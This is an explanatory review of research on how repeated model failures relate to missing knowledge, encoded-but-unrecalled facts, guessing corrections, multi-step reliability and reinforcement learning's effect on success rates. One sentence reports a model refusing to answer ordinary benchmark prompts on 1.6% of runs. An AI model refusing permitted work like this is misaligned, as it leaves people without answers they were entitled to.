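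Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another model compared them with the reference, accepting different forms of the same name. Exact matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. SliCK uses exact matching, so it may have labelled some facts Unknown because the model worded the answer differently, although the examples in SliCK's prompts showed the expected form.

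The researchers added the reference answer to the list of candidates if the model had not produced it. They then tested whether different scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones. For each question, their measure K is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of calling it correct when asked. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on one correct and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly.

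One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, for a K of 0.375, and the probe did so in all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, although it produced "Volvo", which the judge also accepted.

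The probe had a higher average K than every output-based score for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Under a stricter definition, which also required that no other correct answer had appeared and that the reference answer's generation probability was below 1%, the share was 7.2% of all questions, or about an eighth of those with no correct sample.

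The probe may be detecting plausible, well-formed answers rather than the fact itself. The wrong candidates were the model's own guesses, while the added correct answer was a real person or company from a database, so such a probe would rank it higher. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The models gave roughly 220 different answers to each question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 1% of the time. A better control would add a real but wrong person whom the model had never named and measure how often the probe ranked that person first. Gekhman and colleagues did not report such a test, so their 9% may be too high. It may also be too low, because they tried only one kind of probe and another might detect more facts.

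The probe also reads the activations after the model has seen the candidate answer, so it tests whether the model can recognise the right answer and doesn't show that the model can recall it from the question alone. Recognition still requires some stored association, so never producing a fact doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

All 1,000 samples used the same question and instruction. The researchers did not try to optimise the instruction and accept that a carefully written one might work much better. Some of the hidden answers might appear within a few attempts with a different prompt.

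### Encoded facts that models do not recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested encoding and recall without looking inside the models, so it could include commercial ones. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact and used web searches to reject ambiguous ones. The researchers then manually checked facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

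One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions about each fact fall into three groups:

- Two tasks test encoding. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia passage from the point just before the answer, here after the words "along with bassist". In the other, it sees the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence.
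- Four questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a more conversational wording.
- Four multiple-choice versions of these questions test whether the model can recognise the answer.

Thirteen models gave eight responses to each question at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking, meaning reasoning before the final answer. A grader marked the responses, and with c correct and i incorrect responses, the score for a question q was

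g(q) = c/(c + i).

Partial answers and refusals counted as neither correct nor incorrect. A fact counts as encoded if g(q), always measured without thinking, is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counts as known if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. Combining the two tests gives five profiles, shown here as percentages of the facts for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
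|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, 26% to 34% of all the facts were encoded but not recalled (the paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%). With thinking, this share fell to 11% or 12%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall without it, but less than 20% of the facts that they did not encode.

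Thinking also made these models' correct answers more consistent across the eight responses, so it did more than add variety to their guesses. The Gemma models, by contrast, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, gave at least one correct answer to more questions but answered fewer questions reliably.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed it. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than the others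 for any of the 13 models. Changing the wording from formal to conversational made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each of these six tests would encode 98% of the facts and know 52%, even though the tests were equally hard. A comparison using only the two questions that follow the text's order is fairer. GPT-5 still failed at least one of these on 17% of the facts it encoded, so a smaller gap remains.

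A fact also counts as unknown if the model answers one of the questions correctly in only four of eight responses. A "recall failure" can therefore involve a question the model sometimes answers correctly, and the percentages in the table don't show how many encoded facts the models never produced.

### Does completing a passage prove storage?

A model might complete a passage by inferring the answer from clues such as names, dates and places. The passages are about 100 words long. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to select answers that would be hard to guess, but its judgment doesn't measure how well other models can guess them. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test on only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer the answer from most of the passages, though a stronger model may be better at using the same clues.

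It is possible to work out how much this could matter. If a model stores a share x of the facts and guesses a share g of the rest from the passage, the share e that it appears to encode is

e = x + (1 − x)g, so x = (e − g)/(1 − g).

GPT-5 appears to encode 95.3% of the facts. If it could guess half of the facts it didn't store, the true share would be 90.6%, and the other 4.7% would only appear to be encoded. Even if GPT-5 recalled none of that 4.7% without the passage, the share of facts that it stores but doesn't recall directly would fall only from 33.7% to 29.0%. Guessing would have to succeed much more often to overturn the main result. Evaluators could measure the guessing rate g directly with passages about invented people or events after the model's training.

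Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helps mainly with encoded facts because it helps the model find what it has stored. The difference in how much thinking helps is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears, because, as they note, inference from other facts could produce part of it. Facts that are easy to infer from the passage may also be easy to infer by reasoning. These facts would pass the encoding test and then look as if thinking had recovered them.

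A model's failure to complete the passage doesn't prove that it lacks the fact either. It may have learned the fact from a text with different wording and may need that context to recall it. Some facts in the "inference without encoding" group could be stored facts that both encoding tasks missed.

### Correcting for guesses

Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94.4% of the time, so a single success is almost no evidence that the model has learned the fact. Requiring a majority of correct answers, as WikiProfile does, is much safer, because a random guesser gets more than half of eight runs right only 2.7% of the time.

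The standard correction uses the average score. Suppose the model always answers correctly when it knows a fact and picks one of m options at random when it doesn't. The formula from the passage test applies with g = 1/m. If the average score is μ, the known share is

(μ − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

For a score of 70% with four options, this gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%.

The assumption about random guesses often fails. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and attempts each question ten times, with the options reordered each time. The table shows the expected results for three ways of answering the other 400.

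| Behaviour on the 400 unknown questions | Average score | Corrected known share | Correct on all ten runs | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new random choice on every run | 70% | 60% | 600 | 23 |
| One random choice per question, repeated on every run | 70% | 60% | 700 | 300 |
| The same tempting wrong option on every run | 60% | 47% | 600 | 400 |

If the model picks an option at random and repeats it on every run, the correction still works for the average, but 100 of the unknown questions look perfectly known. If the model favors wrong options, it scores below chance on the questions it doesn't know, and the correction subtracts correct guesses it never made. The estimate can then be negative. For example, a model that knows 10% of the answers and always picks a wrong option on the rest would get a known share of −20%.

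Repeated runs can show that the assumption is false, because random guessing leaves few questions that the model never answers correctly. More runs with the same answer options can't show whether repeated correct answers come from lucky guesses or knowledge. Asking the same question without options can help, because the model then has to produce the answer itself.

Ovcharov's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the judges' examination shows how large the error can be. The model saw only the answer options, without the questions, and scored 38.3%. The correction for guessing would nevertheless imply that the model knew 18% of the answers. The model also got about three times as many items wrong on all eight attempts as it would have by guessing at random.

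Some open questions have few plausible answers, even though they come with no list of options. Gekhman and colleagues point out that there are only about 200 national capitals but billions of possible spouses. They class questions about countries, capitals and the languages of written works as easy to guess. All four relations in the follow-up by Kaplan and colleagues are of this kind. A model that always answers "English" when asked for a book's language will be right on every run for English books, and SliCK will label those facts HighlyKnown.

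SliCK's WeaklyKnown category is even more vulnerable to lucky guesses, because one correct answer among the 160 samples is enough. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each sample has an 80% chance of getting it right at least once. Gekhman and colleagues give the profession of Scott McGrew, a journalist, as one example of the category. The model's greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and its sampled answers included "musician" and "journalist". These look more like guesses from a list of common professions than evidence that the model faintly remembers him.

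### Which failures indicate a missing fact

The clearest evidence that a model lacks a fact comes from outside its answers. A model can't have learned a fact that is newer than its training data, such as the recent court ruling in the Colombian law benchmark. It's harder to tell with an old fact on an obscure page, because the model may have seen it in training and not retained it.

The best evidence that a model lacks a fact it could have learned is failure under several different conditions. The model should fail under different wordings, in both directions, with and without thinking, and when given the original passage. It should also do no better than chance on multiple-choice versions with shuffled options. Each test removes one way the fact could be stored but hard to reach. Refusals should be counted separately, because they don't show whether the model could have answered. If the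 model fails all the tests, the most likely explanation is that the fact is missing, although a better prompt or probe could still find it.

A model that fails the plain question but answers correctly after thinking, or when given the fact's original context, usually knows the fact but has trouble recalling it. Those correct answers are weaker evidence if the answer is easy to guess. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer may still know the fact, because a stronger association may be blocking it, as BMW did in the Volvo bus example.

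The most likely explanation for repeated failure also depends on the model's strength. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 had encoded 88% of the facts it couldn't recall without thinking, compared with 14% for the smallest Gemma model. Failure on these questions therefore usually indicates poor recall for GPT-5 and a missing fact for the small model. These percentages apply to Wikipedia facts that passed a strict selection, and strong models may encode a smaller share of more obscure facts.

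Running the same prompt more times can't settle whether a model lacks a fact, because a different prompt may still elicit it. An evaluator would learn more about this from ten runs under each of five conditions than from fifty runs under one.

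## What repeated failure shows about reasoning and reliability

A model can know every fact that a problem requires and still get it wrong, because a mistake in any step of the solution can spoil the answer. If a solution has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability s, the success rate is

p = s^n.

If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it solves the problem on 82% of runs. At 95% per step, the solve rate falls to 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, calls this exponential decline the "Multiplicative Barrier".

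The formula explains why multi-step tasks produce so many intermittent items. A 20-step item has a success rate between 10% and 90% when the reliability of each step is between about 89% and 99.5%, as it is likely to be for a competent but imperfect model. Length alone can also make an item look impossible. A model with 97% reliability per step solves a five-step item on 86% of runs and a 100-step item on 5%, although no single step is harder. In ten runs on the longer item, the model has about a 61% chance of failing every time.

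Real models can do better or worse than the formula predicts. A model that checks its work can correct some of its mistakes. If it corrects half of them, its reliability per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its success rate on 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. But a model can also make the same mistake on every run. If it always misreads the question, its success rate is zero, however well it carries out the other steps.

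### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both occasional slips and steady failures on tasks that take most people about a minute. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The benchmark has 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. They are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three variants that keep the same logic but change details such as names, word order or the layout of the picture. The researchers, all at Google, ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools.

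Their main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that four runs on each of a family's four prompts, 16 in total, are all correct. For a prompt with c correct runs out of six, the estimate of pass^4 is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), and the family score is the product of the four prompts' estimates. A single wrong run among a family's 24 lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 86.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 18.6%. The chance of at least one correct answer in the same 16 runs was between 98.5% and 100% for every model. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying capability. The chance of at least one correct answer is weak support for this conclusion, because it counts a success on any of the four prompts. A model could score 100% while failing every run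 of one prompt in each family.

On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts it failed on only some runs. Six failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, so the first group probably includes some prompts that the model would sometimes pass.

### How the mix of failures differs between models

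The published scores also give the chance of each outcome when a model attempts one prompt four times. The chance that all four runs fail is 100% minus pass@4, the chance that all four succeed is pass^4, and the rest is the chance of a mixed result.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single-run accuracy | All four wrong | Mixed | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 97.5% |
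| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, highest | 97.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 95.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, highest | 68.7% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 52.6% |

At its highest effort, Astra fails all four runs on 84% of the questions it fails at least once, compared with 35% for Flash-Lite. Trying again would therefore rarely help Astra but would often help Flash-Lite.

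However, this share does not change smoothly with strength. It is between 35% and 55% for the other 16 models, and only 38% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which is almost as accurate as Astra. The two rows for Astra suggest that reasoning effort matters as much as strength. More reasoning removed nearly all the mixed results but did not change the share of prompts with four wrong answers.

### Does steady failure mean a missing skill?

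Failing one prompt in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 best models, the correlation between results within a family was 0.09 to 0.20. If the failures came from a missing ability, such as counting objects in a picture, a model should fail all four versions of the task.

Gemini 4 Carbon is typical. Its pass^4 on single prompts was 93.8%. If its failures were independent across prompts, its family pass^4 would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. If they were all concentrated in the same families, it would be about 93.8%. The measured value was 80.5%, about a fifth of the way from 77.4% to 93.8%. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on all six runs.

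Consistent failure on one item is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the skill the item was meant to test. Something particular to the item is the more likely cause, and different models often fail the same item. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant incorrectly in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 runs for the other three prompts combined.

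The models may still lack some narrower ability that only one picture in the family requires. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the error involved a partly hidden or overlapping object, such as keys bunched on a ring. A wrong reference answer could produce the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures and judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be potentially correct or defensible, but it was one of the tested models and may share the other models' mistakes.

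An evaluator who finds an item the model never solves can write a few close variants of it. If the model fails all the variants, a missing skill becomes a much more likely explanation. If the model solves them, the evaluator should examine the original item more closely.

### What more reasoning fixes

Visual errors accounted for about 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning did little to reduce these errors but greatly improved results on text tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This is likely because a model can check a written calculation step by step, while further reasoning about a picture starts from the same mistaken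 perception.

The benefit also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% to 67.6% over the whole benchmark, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about 86% at either setting.

Some errors fit the step-by-step picture well. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer. The picture does not fit the 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the familiar version of a riddle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A few failures had nothing to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

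### Easy for people, hard for models

Before choosing the final families, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate prompts without a calculator. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and most accurate on vision tasks (84%). Models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (98%) and least accurate on vision tasks (83%). Across 19 subcategories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Only the order is comparable, because the models' figures come from the 136 original prompts that passed later checks. Most human errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter.

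The researchers kept a prompt family only if at least three of the four people had solved its original prompt. Of the remaining prompts, those that all four people solved were not easier for models, which averaged 89% on them and 93% on those that three people solved.

The researchers also chose prompts that were hard for models. An original prompt qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs, and a variant qualified only if at least one of seven models failed it. The results therefore describe reliability on known weak spots and provide little evidence about everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were written, but results from tested models still influenced the final set, because the researchers used them in a later audit of the prompts and to choose which variant to drop from each family. Comparing the newer models with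 the older ones used in the first selection probably exaggerates progress. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 84.5% on single runs, partly because its failures had helped to choose the prompts.

### Rare failures that keep coming back

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that scores 99.9% on a benchmark makes only random errors. They took nine school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers in each in about 100,000 ways. Three small models attempted these versions, and a majority vote over several runs decided each model's answer.

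On some problems, most of a model's failures involved a single value. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The model repeatedly calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the recipe's ratio contained one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons although the problem didn't call for it. On another problem, the value 35 appeared in 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures, partly because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

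Kim and colleagues used this pattern to measure very low failure rates with fewer runs. Their program starts with random versions of a problem, then samples more often from the values that appear in failures. It weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This cut the number of runs by a factor of 156 for one combination of model and problem, but by a factor of at most about 17 for every other combination. On one of the problems, the three models' failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%, a difference too small to show in an ordinary benchmark score.

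The majority vote makes failures look more systematic than they are on single runs. If a model's wrong answers agree with each other, it will fail a 16-run vote less than 1% of the time on a version it solves on 80% of runs, but 86% of the time on a version it solves on 40% of runs. Voting removes most random slips and keeps the steady failures. Failures became more concentrated as the number of votes grew, though they were spread much more evenly on a problem where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time. The study shows that steady failures survive in nearly saturated benchmarks, but not that they cause most wrong answers on a single run. Rerunning one version many times would rarely reveal a steady failure, because most versions don't contain the troublesome value.

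### How reinforcement learning moves success rates

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve reasoning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less so. In a standard version, the weight of each attempt is its result, 1 or 0, minus the average result for that problem. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, show that the total push on a problem with success rate p is then proportional to

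p(1 − p).

The training signal is largest when the model's success rate on a problem is 50%, and it vanishes at 0% and 100%. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each gets a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A problem with a 1% success rate produces at least one correct answer in eight attempts only about 8% of the time. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it solves some of the time. On a set of software tasks, Decugis and colleagues found that the standard method raised accuracy by turning moderate success rates into high ones.

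Developers can emphasize harder problems by multiplying the weights by (1 − p)^(α − 1), which moves the peak to p = 1/(1 + α), or one third for α = 2. In these experiments, concentrating on problems with success rates between 25% and 40% gave the highest pass@100.

### Does training make never-solved items solvable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. The models with RLVR did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the models without it caught up and usually overtook them. The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on. The last column is the second divided by the third.

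| Training steps | Single-run accuracy | Solved at least once in 256 runs | Average success rate on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 15% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 37% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 41% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 44% |

After training, the model solved problems much more reliably, but there were slightly fewer problems it could solve at all. A histogram for another benchmark showed the same change, with more problems at success rates near 100%, fewer at 10% or 20%, and more at exactly 0%. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

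Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not add new reasoning abilities. Part of their evidence is that the model before RLVR assigns a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every k.

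One reply is that the untrained models' late successes are due to luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a run as correct only if a second model also approved its reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its untrained version at every number of runs up to 1,024. The paper also proves that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning, provided it reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

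Luck can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where passing every test by chance is very unlikely. They also read the solutions to 25 hard GSM8K problems that the untrained model had occasionally solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Wen and colleagues' result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that may reject sound but incomplete solutions.

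A second reply is that RLVR makes some never-solved problems solvable, but the model loses the ability to solve a larger number. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems from three benchmarks while training a model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, the model had failed all 256 runs on 265 problems. After two passes through the training data it solved 70 of them at least once, and after 20 passes it solved 38. By then it had also lost 152 of the 711 problems it could solve before training.

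The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. Chen and colleagues point out that one success after training and none before could easily be chance, while five successes against none would happen only 3% of the time if the success rate had not changed. Only three of the 70 newly solved problems were solved at least five times after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had been solved at least five times before it.

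The untrained model would also have solved some of the 265 problems with more attempts. Its pass@k was still rising between 128 and 256 runs, and if that continued at the same rate, another 256 runs would solve roughly 30 to 40 of them. So the 38 problems solved at the end of training are not evidence of a gain, but the 70 solved early in training may be.

Chen and colleagues blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on two difficult benchmarks. The model could still solve some of those problems, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. A refined version of the method matched or beat the untrained model's pass@256 on four benchmarks. The gains were at most 0.4 points, except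 on AIME 2025, where the gain was 10 points, or three problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues, by contrast, that practice on problems a model can already solve enables it to solve problems it could not solve before. The step-by-step formula shows how this could work. If practice raises the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%, the success rate on a 100-step problem rises from 0.6% to 37%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step. The two accounts are compatible if practice improves shared steps early in training and later narrows the range of methods the model tries.

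The order of these effects is also in dispute. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training may narrow what a model can solve and that prolonged training expands it. But in Chen and colleagues' data, newly solved problems peaked early and losses accumulated later. The number of problems solved in Yue and colleagues' experiment also kept falling.

A problem that a model stops solving after training may still be within its ability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, to separate the choice of a first step from the work that follows. Training shifted the probabilities of opening steps 11 to 16 times as much as those of the later computation. The model could still carry out the neglected solutions but rarely started them. Changes aimed at the opening step restored up to 38%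 of the solution coverage without lowering single-run accuracy. Changing the prompt did not work.

Single-run accuracy can hide such losses, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers also report which problems the original model solved over repeated attempts but the trained model did not.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics and programming. Frontier models now solve FrontierMath problems that no model could solve in 2025, but their developers changed much more than the reinforcement learning, so that progress doesn't settle the question.
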